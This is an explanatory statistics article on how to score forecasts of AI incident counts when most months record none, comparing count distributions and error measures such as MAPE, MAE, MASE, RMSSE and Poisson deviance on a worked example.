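# Scoring forecasts of AI incident counts when most periods record zero events

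## What does it mean to forecast incidents when most months have none?

An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system helped cause harm, such as a robotaxi dragging a pedestrian along the road or a fraudster using a cloned voice to empty someone's bank account. Several organisations keep public records of these incidents, and researchers have begun to forecast how many the records will include next month or next year. Scoring a forecast means comparing it with the incident count, which is the number of incidents a named source records for the period, and using the comparison to calculate a score that can rank forecasters. This is routine for most forecasts, but it is difficult when the kind of incident being forecast is rare, because most months have none and a forecaster who predicts "none" every month will usually be right.

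An AI incident count depends on how the tracker defines an incident. As of July 2025 there was no consensus definition, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The two trackers that supply the incident figures in Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), use different criteria for what counts as one.

The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, relies on human editors who work from public documents, mostly news stories. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Ten articles about one crash count as one incident with ten reports.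 Editors prefer to date an incident by when it happened, so a March crash belongs to March even if newspapers don't report it until June.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the other tracker, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, and language models then label each AI-related event as an incident, a hazard or neither. An incident must involve actual harm, while a hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to harm. So if a bank clerk stops a customer from wiring money to a voice-cloning scammer, the AI Incident Database would count it as an incident, but the OECD, by its own definition, would presumably count it as a hazard.

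Incident totals vary widely between sources. Stanford HAI reports 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for all of 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and 435 in the OECD monitor for January 2026 alone. A forecast of "AI incidents next month" that names no source therefore cannot be scored, because there is no single count to compare it with.

At 362 incidents a year, the AI Incident Database averages about 30 a month, so its monthly totals are not sparse. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 148 new entries from May to July 2026. Zeros appear in finer counts, by day or by type of incident. The same 362 incidents average just under one a day, and if they occurred independently, about 37% of days would have none. Monthly counts of a single type can be close to zero, but they can also rise. Deepfake incidents in the database averaged 0.2 a month from 2017 to mid-2020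 and 13.2 a month from February to September 2025.

### The self-driving series

Self-driving cars supply a well-documented sparse case. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, collected the database's autonomous-vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. There are 75 of them in 128 months. In 73 of those months, or 57%, the database has no incident, and no month has more than four. The paper prints a mean of 0.62 a month and a variance of 0.75. Dividing 75 by 128 gives 0.59, and the small gap may come from the correction that Abraham and colleagues apply to recent months for late reports. Either way the mean is about 0.6. (By the year, the same series averages seven incidents, and an empty year would be a freak.)

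The category is broader than its name suggests. It includes Tesla cases in which a human was supposed to be supervising, and even a 2017 incident involving the Waze navigation app and wildfires. A month with a count of zero means only that the database has no incidents dated to that month. Incidents may still have happened.

These are counts of incidents, not media reports. The 75 incidents drew 565 reports, about seven and a half each, and the reports come in bursts. Elsewhere in the paper, Abraham and colleagues mention variances 12 to 14 times the mean, which seems to refer to counts by report date. Someone forecasting press coverage of self-driving accidents has to predict a much more variable series than someone forecasting the accidents.

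### Distributions for small counts

The simplest model for such a series is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that arrive independently of one another at a constant rate. If the mean is μ, the probability of exactly y events in a month is

P(Y = y) = e^(−μ) · μ^y / y!

A Poisson forecast requires estimating only the mean, μ, which is also the variance. With μ = 0.6, the probabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 incidents are 0.549, 0.329, 0.099, 0.020 and 0.003, and the probability of five or more is 0.0004.

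An ordinary Poisson process with this mean leaves 55% of months empty. Over 128 months that comes to about 70, and chance alone would shift the number by five or six in either direction, so the 73 empty months in the self-driving series fit. The 55 months with incidents fit too, averaging 1.36 incidents each, compared with 1.33 for the Poisson process.

A series is zero-inflated when it has more zeros than an ordinary count distribution fitted to it would produce. The self-driving series is therefore not zero-inflated, despite its many empty months. *Zero-Inflated Model Lab* (Rodriguez de Rivera Ortega, 2026) warns ecologists against assuming that many zeros imply zero inflation, since low expected counts produce plenty of zeros without any special mechanism. A series with the same mean of 0.6 could be zero-inflated if 80% of its months were empty and the rest averaged three incidents each.

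For data like that there is the zero-inflated Poisson model, which Feng (2021), in *A comparison of zero-inflated and hurdle models for modeling zero-inflated count data*, writes as

P(Y = 0) = π + (1 − π) · e^(−μ)

P(Y = y) = (1 − π) · e^(−μ) · μ^y / y!  for y > 0

Here π is the probability that an incident was impossible that month. Feng calls the resulting zeros structural, unlike sampling zeros, which occur when an incident was possible but by chance did not happen. For self-driving cars, a month before any company had put a vehicle on a public road would be a structural zero.

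A hurdle model cuts the problem differently. It gives zero a probability p of its own and then spreads the remainder over the positive counts:

P(Y = 0) = p

P(Y = y) = (1 − p) · [e^(−μ) · μ^y / y!] / (1 − e^(−μ))  for y > 0

Dividing by 1 − e^(−μ) rescales the Poisson part's other probabilities to sum to one, since that part can no longer produce a zero. If p equals e^(−μ), the model reduces to a plain Poisson. A larger p gives more zeros than the Poisson would, and a smaller p gives fewer. Feng points out that the zero-inflated model cannot represent the case with fewer zeros. The two-part structure is appealing for incident forecasting because it matches two questions people already ask, whether there will be an incident and, if so, how many.

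The remaining worry about the Poisson is its variance. Real incidents can cluster, and then the counts spread more widely than their mean allows. The negative binomial distribution handles this with an extra parameter r:

P(Y = y) = Γ(y + r) / (Γ(r) · y!) · (μ / (μ + r))^y · (r / (μ + r))^r

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. The variance, μ + μ²/r, is always greater than the mean, and the distribution approaches the Poisson as r grows. Forecasters of slow-moving stock, whose sales records also contain many zeros, generally prefer the negative binomial to the Poisson because its variance exceeds its mean, according to Damato, Rubattu and colleagues (2026) in *Intermittent time series forecasting*.

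The self-driving series gives little or no reason to replace the Poisson model with a negative binomial. The best fit that Abraham and colleagues found corresponds to r = 2, which at a mean of 0.6 gives a variance of 0.78, close to the observed 0.75. But the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole series, so higher is better) rises only from −132.49 to −132.39. For deepfake incidents, the same change raises it from −169.71 to −163.48, a real improvement, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to viral cases such as the fake images of Taylor Swift in January 2024. They also tried zero-inflated models but did not adopt them.

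The number of months with no incidents doesn't help us choose between the two distributions here. The negative binomial with r = 2 predicts about 76 such months out of 128, the Poisson predicts 70, and the actual count of 73 is halfway between them. They differ more in the tail, where a month with four or more incidents comes about once in 25 years under the Poisson and about once in seven years under the negative binomial. This difference matters most to anyone who has to prepare for bad months, but a decade of data provides almost no evidence about it.

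The rate of 0.6 incidents a month may also not be constant. In one regression, Abraham and colleagues find the expected count growing by about 44% every 37 months, which would take it from roughly 0.3 a month in 2014 to 1.1 in early 2025. A straight-line fit in the same paper shows no significant trend, so the size of the rise is uncertain. A rising rate would push the variance of the monthly counts above their mean even if incidents did not cluster. It would also mean that 0.6, though a fair average for the decade, could be a poor forecast for the following month.

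### Points, intervals and whole distributions

A forecast can take several forms. A point forecast is a single number. An interval gives a range with a stated chance of containing the outcome. A predictive distribution gives a probability for every possible count, and a point or an interval can be calculated from it, though not the other way round.

Abraham and colleagues used a standard time-series model to forecast 0.8 self-driving incidents for each of the twelve months from March 2025, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 2.5. The 0.8 makes sense as an average, although no single month can have 0.8 incidents. The negative lower bound is a bigger problem, because a count cannot be below zero. It arises because the model treats counts as if they followed a bell curve, and with a mean this close to zero, a good part of the curve falls below zero. Abraham and colleagues call the negative values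 an artefact and recommend count models for probabilistic work.

The upper end of the interval happens to be about right, since a Poisson distribution with mean 0.8 puts 95.3% of its probability on the counts 0, 1 and 2. But the interval doesn't show how that probability is split, with 45% on zero, 36% on one and 14% on two. When only three counts are at all likely, that split is nearly all the information in the forecast.

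A predictive distribution is also harder to grade. Suppose the forecast for March is a Poisson distribution with mean 0.6, and two incidents occur. The forecast gave that outcome about a 10% chance, so the result doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. An empty March would not have shown that it was right either. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each pair of forecast and outcome, with lower being better. The average penalty over many months can then be compared between forecasters and against a simple baseline such as past frequencies. The rule has to be chosen with care, since a bad one can reward forecasters for reporting something other than what they believe.

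### A small example

Twelve invented months are enough to show how the various penalties behave. Let the monthly counts be

0, 1, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 2

This example series has seven zeros, three ones and two twos. That makes seven incidents in a year, or a mean of 0.58 a month, very near the yearly average for self-driving cars. The share of empty months, 58%, is also close to the real share.

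Two forecasters compete to predict monthly incident counts over a year. One gives the all-zero forecast, which puts all its probability on zero every month. The other forecasts a Poisson distribution with mean 0.6 every month. Neither learns anything during the year or knows which months will have incidents.

| Incidents in the month | Probability under "always 0" | Probability under "Poisson with mean 0.6" | Months out of 12 the Poisson implies | Months in the example series |
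|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.549 | 6.6 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.329 | 4.0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.099 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.04 | 0 |

The Poisson forecast matches the year about as well as one could hope from twelve months. The "always 0" forecast assigns zero probability to what happened in five of them. It is also useless for preparing for incidents, because it would be the same for a technology that had never hurt anyone.

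An accuracy measure that looks only at the most likely count cannot distinguish the forecaster who always predicts 0 from the Poisson forecaster. The Poisson forecaster also answers 0 every month, because 0 is its most likely count, with a probability of 0.549. Both forecasters are therefore right in seven months and wrong in five. They differ only in the 45% probability that the Poisson forecaster gives to at least one incident, which this measure does not count.

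## Why do percentage errors fail?

Counting how often a forecaster names the right number ignores how far off the wrong answers are. The most familiar measure that takes the size of a miss into account is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. For each period, take the gap between the forecast f and the actual count y, ignore its sign, and divide by the actual count. Then average over the n periods:

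MAPE = (1/n) · Σ |f − y| / y

A forecast of 10 incidents when 8 occur has an absolute percentage error of 2/8, or 25%. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) tabulates three surveys of businesses from 1995 to 2007, in which between 44% and 52% of respondents used absolute percentage errors, more than used absolute or squared errors. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) notes that most textbooks recommend the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), but advises against it. At least one published forecast of AI incident counts also reports MAPE.

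Percentage errors divide by y, which is zero in seven of the twelve months in the example series. In those months, a positive forecast has an infinite percentage error and a forecast of zero gives 0/0. Either way, the average for the year is undefined for any forecaster. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), which compares Google's forecasting model TimesFM-3 with classical methods on simulated data, had this problem with every one of its intermittent series (series with many zeros). Its MAPE comparison therefore excludes them, although the other error measures disagreed most on that type of series.

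### Repairs

Anyone who still wants to use a percentage error has to decide how to handle months with no incidents. Kolassa (2023) argues in *How We Deal with Zero Actuals Has a Huge Impact* that this decision greatly affects both MAPE and which forecast minimises it.

The table below applies the usual fixes for percentage errors to the example series. Three of the forecasters give the same number every month: 0, 0.6 or 1. The fourth is an imaginary near-perfect forecaster who gives the exact count in the five months with incidents and 0.1 in the seven without. A sensible measure should rank this forecaster first. The 0.6 forecaster has the best claim to second place, because its forecasts add up to 7.2 incidents over the year and 7 occurred. No row of the table gives that order.

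| Repair | Always 0 | Always 0.6 | Always 1 | Near-perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the empty months | 100% | 52% | 20% | 0% |
| Add 0.1 to every denominator | 39% | 370% | 591% | 58% |
| Add 1 to every denominator | 24% | 48% | 64% | 6% |
| Charge f in an empty month | 42% | 57% | 67% | 6% |
| Charge f/(1 + f) in an empty month | 42% | 44% | 38% | 5% |
| Symmetric MAPE, counting 0/0 as 0 | 83% | 147% | 128% | 117% |
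| Symmetric MAPE, leaving out 0/0 | 200% | 147% | 128% | 117% |
| Arctangent version, counting 0/0 as 0 (in radians) | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Total error divided by total incidents | 100% | 117% | 129% | 10% |
| Measure against the average count | 100% | 3% | 71% | 107% |

Many commercial packages silently drop the empty months from the error calculation, according to Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2014) in *Mean-based error measures for intermittent demand forecasting*. Dropping them makes a constant forecast of 1 look best of the three, with a 20% error, although it predicts 12 incidents in a year that had 7. Forecasts for empty months also stop affecting the score, so the near-perfect forecaster could have predicted 50 instead of 0.1 in all seven and still scored 0%.

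**Adding a constant** to the denominator keeps all twelve months in the average, but the result depends heavily on the constant's size. *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026) uses 0.1 in the denominator of the symmetric measure discussed below. With 0.1 in the denominator of ordinary MAPE, a forecast of 0.6 in an empty month counts as a 600% error, and the seven empty months dominate the average. The near-perfect forecaster then scores worse than the all-zero one, with an error of 58% against 39%. With a constant of 1, the near-perfect forecaster scores better, with an error of 6% against 24%. The order flips at a constant of about 0.16, and we have no reason specific to AI incidents to choose a value on one side of 0.16 over the other. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a pharmaceutical sales forecasting system, uses the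 more honest method of reporting where the denominator is undefined instead of filling in an arbitrary number.

West (2020), in *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting*, describes this zero-adjusted version, which gives empty months their own penalty. The simplest penalty is the forecast f itself, so forecasting 1 when nothing happens is penalized as much as forecasting 0 when one incident happens. West warns that this can push the best forecast to zero more aggressively than the forecaster wants, and suggests gentler penalties such as f/(1 + f). On the example series, the gentler penalty moves a constant forecast of 1 from last place among the three constants to first, and 0.6 from second to last.

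**Symmetric MAPE.** This divides by the average of the forecast and the actual count:

sMAPE = (1/n) · Σ 2|f − y| / (f + y)

When y is zero, the sMAPE fraction becomes 2f/f, so any positive forecast gets the maximum error of 200%. A forecast of 0.1 incidents in a month with none therefore gets the same score as a forecast of 1,000. *A New Metric for Lumpy and Intermittent Demand Forecasts* (Martin, Spitzer and Kühl, 2020) gives an example in which one model predicts a sale of eight units one period too early and another predicts four units in that same empty period. Both get an sMAPE of 0.667, although their mean absolute errors are 1.14 and 0.86.

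When the actual count and the forecast are both zero, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) gives 0/0, and the evaluator has to choose a convention. If those months are scored as 0, the all-zero forecast beats every other forecast in the table, including the near-perfect one. If they are left out, the all-zero forecast scores 200%, the worst possible. Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, adds that on count data the forecast that minimises sMAPE is always a whole number, and is zero when the series is sparse enough. He calls the measure "either unnecessary or dangerous". Researchers are still looking for a version that can handle zeros. In 2025 the journal of the International Institute of Forecasters published Slawek Smyl's proposal for a "Sparse-Proof MAPE", with a commentary by Kolassa.

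**The arctangent version.** Kim and Kim (2016), in *A new metric of absolute percentage error for intermittent demand forecasts*, treat the percentage error as the slope of a line and use the angle of the line instead:

MAAPE = (1/n) · Σ arctan(|f − y| / y)

The arctangent of an infinite percentage error is π/2, about 1.57, so the penalty for a positive forecast in an empty month is now finite. But it is still the same for a forecast of 0.1 as for one of 1,000. The all-zero forecast gets a penalty of 0.79 in each month with an incident. If 0/0 counts as 0, it gets no penalty in the other months, and its average penalty is 0.33, compared with 0.92 for the near-perfect forecaster.

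There is also some evidence that the measure is a poor target for fitting models. Vanegas Arias, Lensu and Ruiz Palacios (2025), in *A Symmetric Relative-Error Loss Function for Intermittent Multiscale Signal Modelling*, fitted a standard seasonal method to 6,000 weekly sales series. Minimising the arctangent error gave a mean absolute error of about 81,000 on the held-out weeks, because a few of the fitted models went badly wrong. Minimising squared error gave 231. They point out that this contradicts Kim and Kim's results. However, they were promoting a rival measure, and a bad target for fitting could still be usable for scoring forecasts.

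**Total error divided by total incidents** is finite if the year has even one incident, because the division happens once, at the end. *Advantages of the MAD/Mean ratio over the MAPE* (Kolassa and Schütz, 2007) recommended it for intermittent series. When all counts are positive, it equals an average of the percentage errors weighted by each month's count. It gives the near-perfect forecaster a fair score of 10%. But an all-zero forecast scores exactly 100% on any series, and on this one it beats a forecast of 0.6, which scores 117%. The ratio is the mean absolute error divided by the average count, so it also favors zero forecasts on sparse data. *Error measures*, a chapter in a textbook that Kolassa later co-wrote, calls all such rescaled absolute errors useless for count data.

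**Measuring against the average.** Prestwich and colleagues propose replacing each month's actual count with the underlying average rate in both the numerator and the denominator of the percentage error. The example series has an average of 7/12, so a forecast of 0.6 is only 3% off. In simulations with known rates, their measure ranked three forecasting methods in the order the researchers had specified in advance as correct, with the all-zero forecast last. Leaving out the months with no incidents did not produce that order.

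For real incidents nobody knows the underlying rate, so it has to be estimated from the same data, as a yearly mean or a moving average. The measure can also give worse scores to forecasters who know more than the average rate. With a yearly mean of 0.58, the near-perfect forecaster scores 107%, worse than the all-zero forecast, because their forecast is far from that mean in every month. That may not matter to a warehouse manager who only needs the average rate of demand, but it makes the measure unsuitable for comparing people who might be able to predict incidents.

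### Which forecast does MAPE favour?

Suppose all the counts are positive, so that MAPE is at least defined. It still has a bias, and the reason takes only one line of algebra. If a forecaster gives probability P(y) to each count, the expected percentage error of a forecast f is

Σ P(y) · |f − y| / y = Σ [P(y)/y] · |f − y|

The right-hand side is an expected absolute error in which each count's probability is divided by the count. The median minimises expected absolute error, so the best forecast under MAPE is the median of a distribution with probabilities proportional to P(y)/y, as Gneiting explains. This distribution puts more weight on small counts than P does, so the best forecast usually lies below the ordinary median.

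The textbook chapter illustrates this with a die. Forecasting the average roll, 3.5, gives an expected MAPE of 71%, while forecasting 2 gives 52%. MAPE divides each error by the actual roll, so the rolls 1 to 6 get weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6. These weights add up to 2.45, and the running total passes half of that at 2, which is therefore the forecast with the lowest expected MAPE.

A forecast can't go below zero, so its percentage error is at most 100% when it is too low but has no limit when it is too high. Choosing between forecasting methods by MAPE therefore tends to favor methods that predict too little. *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* proposes using the logarithm of forecast over actual to correct this bias, but that doesn't help with incident counts because the logarithm is undefined when either number is zero.

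The bias can be very large when outcomes are close to zero. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared a statistician who knew the true expected value each day with a pessimist who always forecast 0.05. The pessimist's average percentage error was about one-eighteenth of the statistician's. A forecaster who knew the scoring rule and forecast 0.0000000001 every day had an even lower average error, 100%.

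If the scorer drops months with no incidents, the forecast that minimizes expected percentage error is the median after dividing each count's probability by the count. For a Poisson distribution with mean μ, this gives weights proportional to μ, μ²/4, μ³/18 and so on for 1, 2, 3 and more incidents. The weighted median is 1 for every μ up to about 2.2, so a forecaster who expects one incident in ten years and a forecaster who expects two a month should both answer 1.

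### The case for percentages

MAPE's defenders like it because it is easy to read and has no units. An error of 10 incidents is small for a month with 435, as in the OECD monitor, and large for a month with 30, as in the AI Incident Database. Expressed as percentages, 2% and 33%, the two errors can be compared directly. Martin and colleagues, who reject MAPE for sparse data, still rate it as easy to interpret. *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, compares the main measures on statistical and user-oriented criteria and favors symmetric MAPE and mean squared error for reporting the results of a single method.

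Percentage errors are easy to read, but whether one is good depends on the size of the counts. Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts*, divide total error by total count and point out that 70% is excellent for a product that sells about one unit a day, while 20% is disappointing for one that sells a hundred. The difference arises because chance variation is a much bigger share of a small count. For a Poisson series with a mean of 0.6, even someone who knew the rate exactly and forecast it every month would have an expected error of 110%, so an error that large doesn't show that the forecaster is incompetent.

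Most of these problems disappear for large yearly totals. A forecast of 330 for the AI Incident Database's 362 incidents in 2025 would have been off by 9%, which is easy to interpret. The downward bias is also tiny if the forecaster is confident. For a Poisson distribution with a mean of 362, dividing the probabilities by the counts lowers the median by about one incident.

The downward bias from percentage error grows with the forecaster's uncertainty. One of West's examples is a skewed (lognormal) forecast with a median of 14 and a variance of 0.09 on the logarithmic scale, or roughly 30% either way. The best forecast under percentage error is 12.8. With the same spread around a median of 500 incidents a year, the best forecast would be 457. That much uncertainty is plausible for a database whose yearly total rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025.

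## Why do absolute errors favour a forecast of zero?

The simplest way to avoid dividing by zero is not to divide at all. The mean absolute error, or MAE, averages the gaps between forecast and count. The mean squared error, or MSE, averages the squares of those gaps:

MAE = (1/n) · Σ |f − y|

MSE = (1/n) · Σ (f − y)²

The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the MSE, so it is measured in incidents. MAE, MSE and RMSE are defined for any series, however many zeros it has. On sparse counts, though, MAE and MSE can rank two forecasters in opposite orders.

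In the example series, a constant forecast of 0 is exactly right in seven months, off by one incident in three months and off by two in the other two months, for an MAE of 7/12, or 0.58. A constant forecast of 0.6 is never exactly right and has an MAE of 0.68, so the zero forecast does better on this measure. Under MSE, the zero forecast does much worse, scoring 0.92 against 0.58 for the forecast of 0.6.

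### The median and the mean

The reversal has a short proof. Suppose a forecaster raises the forecast from f to f + d, where d is tiny. The error grows by d if the count turns out at or below f, and shrinks by d if it turns out above f. The expected absolute error therefore changes by

d · [P(Y ≤ f) − P(Y > f)]

Raising the forecast lowers the expected absolute error as long as more than half of the probability lies above the forecast, so the error is smallest at the median. If more than half of all periods are empty, the median is zero, and any increase from zero makes the expected error larger. In the example series, 7/12 of the months are empty and 5/12 are not, so between 0 and 1 each unit of forecast adds 2/12 to the expected error. A forecast of 0.6 therefore raises the error by 0.1, from 0.58 to 0.68.

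For squared error, let m be the mean of Y and write f − Y as (f − m) + (m − Y). Squaring and averaging gives

E(f − Y)² = (f − m)² + Var(Y)

because the cross term averages to zero. The forecaster controls only (f − m)², which disappears when the forecast equals the mean.

A Poisson series has more than half of its periods empty when its mean is below 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The self-driving series, with a mean of about 0.6 incidents a month, is below that threshold. The best forecast under MAE is 0 at a mean of 0.69 incidents a month and 1 at a mean of 0.70. Forecasting 1 every month predicts 12 incidents in a year that should have about eight.

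Kolassa (2016) illustrates this in *Assessing predictive count data distributions* with three Poisson series whose means are 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6. The best forecast under MAE is 0 for all three. Even if incidents became twelve times as common, with the mean rising from 0.05 to 0.6, raising the forecast would not improve the expected MAE. Kolassa recommends that anyone who must report MAE also report the bias. On the example series, the bias would show that the all-zero forecast is seven incidents too low over the year.

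Other averages of the errors favour a forecast of zero even more. On the example series, the all-zero forecast has a median absolute error of 0, a perfect score, because more than half of the months have no incidents. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n errors, is zero if any error is zero. According to *Reframing demand forecasting* (2021), Syntetos recommended in 2001 a relative version of this measure for irregular demand, and Teunter and Duncan pointed out in 2009 that an all-zero forecast gets an error of zero on it.

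Counting over longer periods removes most of the conflict between MAE and MSE. If yearly counts follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 7.2 incidents, the median is 7, so both measures favour nearly the same forecast. However, switching from monthly to yearly counts leaves one outcome a year to score instead of twelve.

### Naming the target first

MAE is a good way to score forecasts of the median, but problems arise when people ask for "a forecast" and choose the score afterwards. Gneiting argues that a point forecast can only be scored meaningfully if the organiser, in advance, either announces the scoring function, so that forecasters can tailor their number to it, or names the feature of the distribution they want, such as the mean, and then uses a score that matches it. A score matches a feature (is "consistent" with it) if reporting that feature gives the lowest expected penalty,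 whatever the forecaster believes.

In a simulation of price forecasts, a pessimist had a slightly lower mean absolute error than a statistician, 0.96 against 0.97. A third forecaster, with the same knowledge as the statistician, reported the median, which was 45.5% of the expected value, and scored 0.86. Under squared error the statistician beat the pessimist, 5.07 to 7.61, although each forecaster's knowledge of the prices was the same under both measures.

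The same mismatch can make comparisons between models unfair. In *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) criticise machine-learning papers that compare methods by MAE after training the new method on absolute error and its rivals on squared error. The rivals learn to forecast the mean, and MAE then penalises them for not forecasting the median.

A question such as "How many self-driving incidents will the AI Incident Database record for March?" is ambiguous, because one careful forecaster may answer 0, meaning the most likely count, and another may answer 0.6, meaning the average. Asking for "the expected number, decimals allowed" and telling forecasters in advance that they will be scored by squared error would remove the ambiguity.

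A single extreme month can dominate squared error. If one month had four incidents, a forecast of 0.6 would have a squared error of 11.56 for that month, more than its total of 6.92 for the whole example year. An organiser who suspects that a burst of duplicate or miscoded entries could produce such a month has some reason to use absolute error and ask for the median instead. But when most months record no incidents, everybody already knows that the median is zero, so a contest to forecast it is hardly worth holding.

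### What scaling cures

Neither MAE nor MSE allows a fair average over several series, because the busiest category would decide the ranking. Hyndman and Koehler, in the paper that advised against MAPE, proposed dividing by the error that a "same as last period" forecast would have made on past data. With n past periods and h forecast periods, the two main versions are

MASE = [(1/h) · Σ |f − y|] / [(1/(n − 1)) · Σ |y(t) − y(t−1)|]

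RMSSE = √{ [(1/h) · Σ (f − y)²] / [(1/(n − 1)) · Σ (y(t) − y(t−1))²] }

where the sums on top run over the forecast periods and the sums underneath over the past.

Suppose, for illustration, that the example series also serves as the past data used for scaling. Its eleven month-to-month changes add up to 12 in absolute size and 18 when squared, so the divisors are 1.09 for MASE and 1.64, before taking the root, for RMSSE. The all-zero forecast has a better MASE than the forecast of 0.6 (0.53 against 0.63) but a worse RMSSE (0.75 against 0.59). On one series the divisor is the same for every forecaster, so scaling can't change their ranking, and MASE has the same bias towards zero as MAE.

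The M5 forecasting contest, held in 2020, scored forecasts of Walmart's daily sales of 3,049 products in ten stores using squared errors. Its predecessor, M4, had used a variant of MASE. According to the organisers' paper, *M5 accuracy competition* (2021), they made the change because many of the new series had long runs of days without a sale. Absolute errors would have given better scores to forecasts close to zero, but the aim was to forecast average sales. *On Forecast Stability* (2023) likewise uses MASE for monthly series from the earlier contests and RMSSE for intermittent sales. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) finds no consensus on the best measure for point forecasts, but adopts RMSSE for sparse sales data, as does *The cost of ensembling* (2025).

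Both scaled errors are undefined if every past count is the same, which for rare events means every count is zero. At 0.05 incidents a month, 55% of twelve-month windows contain no incidents (e^(−0.6) = 0.549). At 0.2 a month, the rate of deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database up to mid-2020, the share is 9%. The M5 organisers avoided this problem by starting each product's history at its first sale, but that doesn't help with a kind of incident that has never happened, and forecasters are often most interested in those.

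A nearly empty history also distorts MASE. If a category had one isolated incident in the past 36 months, its month-to-month changes average 2/35, or 0.057. A forecaster who says 0 for a month that then has one incident gets a MASE of 17.5 for that month, enough to outweigh a dozen ordinary categories in an average. Prestwich and colleagues report a related objection from Kolassa and Schütz, that two series with identical forecasts and outcomes get different MASEs if their histories differ. This matters for AI incidents because categories can change quickly. A scale taken from the quiet years of deepfakes would make every present-day error look very large.

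The square root in RMSSE can also bring back the advantage of forecasting zero, because the M5 formula takes the root within each series and then averages the results over series. Suppose there are many categories, each a Poisson series with a true rate of 0.05 events a month, and each is scored over one year. More than half of these years have no events, and in such a year a forecast of 0.05 has an RMSE of 0.05, much larger than its MSE of 0.0025. Averaged over all the categories, the RMSE is about 0.17 for a forecast of 0.05, the true rate, and about 0.15 for a forecast of zero. Dividing each category's errors by a scale computed from its past does not change this. Averaging the squared scaled errors over all series before taking the root, or not taking the root at all, avoids the problem.

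### Poisson deviance

Even plain squared error can favour a forecast of zero. The expected MSE is (f − m)² plus a constant, where f is the forecast and m is the true mean, so a forecast of more than twice the true mean scores worse than a forecast of zero. If the true rate is 0.05 incidents a month, for example, a forecast of 0.11 does worse than zero. This may partly explain a result by Teunter and Duncan that Prestwich and colleagues report. On a large set of air force spare parts, both RMSE and MAE ranked the all-zero forecast above a moving average and above exponential smoothing, which is a weighted average of past counts that gives recent ones more weight.

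The Poisson deviance is also at its lowest, on average, when the forecast equals the mean, but it judges errors relative to the size of the forecast:

D = (2/n) · Σ [y · ln(y/f) − y + f]

In an empty month the logarithmic term counts as zero and the penalty is 2f. If the mean is m, the expected penalty changes with f at the rate 2(1 − m/f), which is zero at f = m. This holds for any distribution with that mean, Poisson or not. Gneiting explains that the choice is wider still. By a theorem of Savage's from 1971, the well-behaved scores that match the mean are exactly those of the form

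φ(y) − φ(f) − φ′(f) · (y − f)

with φ a convex function. Taking φ(x) = x² gives squared error, and φ(x) = 2x · ln x gives the Poisson deviance.

Squared error and the deviance differ at low rates. Squared error adds the same 0.0225 to the average penalty for forecasting 0.2 when the rate is 0.05 as for forecasting 0.75 when the rate is 0.6. The deviance adds 0.16 for the first forecast, which is four times the true rate, and 0.03 for the second, which is only 25% too high. The deviance is also less sensitive to extreme months. On the example series, a month with four incidents gives a forecast of 0.6 about eight times its average penalty under the deviance, compared with twenty times under squared error.

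On that series the deviance is 1.09 for a forecast of 0.6 and 1.30 for a forecast of 1. For the all-zero forecast it is infinite, because ln(y/0) is infinite in any month with an incident. This is arguably fair, since a forecast of zero for the average means that incidents cannot happen, but it causes problems in practice. One incident would give an infinite score to a forecaster who had rounded 0.04 to 0, and organisers cannot usefully average an infinite score with others. If they replace zeros with a small floor, the score depends mainly on the floor they choose. The all-zero forecast gets 4.7 with a floor of 0.01 and 7.4 with a floor of 0.001. The deviance also has no natural unit, so readers need a baseline to tell whether 1.09 is good.

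### Scoring against the rate instead of the count

Prestwich and colleagues replace each period's count with the underlying average in MAE, MSE and other errors, as they do in MAPE, and call the results mean-based. In one of their simulations, a sale occurred in 20% of periods and was almost always of a single unit. They compared the all-zero forecast with exponential smoothing and with a variant of Croston's method, which divides the typical size of a sale by the typical gap between sales. Over 100,000 periods, the ordinary MAE was 0.20 for the all-zero forecast and 0.32 for both of the others. Measured against the true mean, the errors were 0.03 for Croston's method, 0.07 for exponential smoothing and 0.20 for the all-zero forecast.

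One advantage of the mean-based squared error is that it leaves out the noise in the counts. On the example series, a forecast of 0.6 has an MSE of 0.577, of which 0.576 is the variance of the counts. Its mean-based squared error is 0.0003, which shows much better how close the forecast came to the average.

| Measure on the example series | Always 0 | Always 0.6 | Always 1 | Near-perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
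| MAE | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| MSE | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.006 |
| RMSE | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| MASE | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
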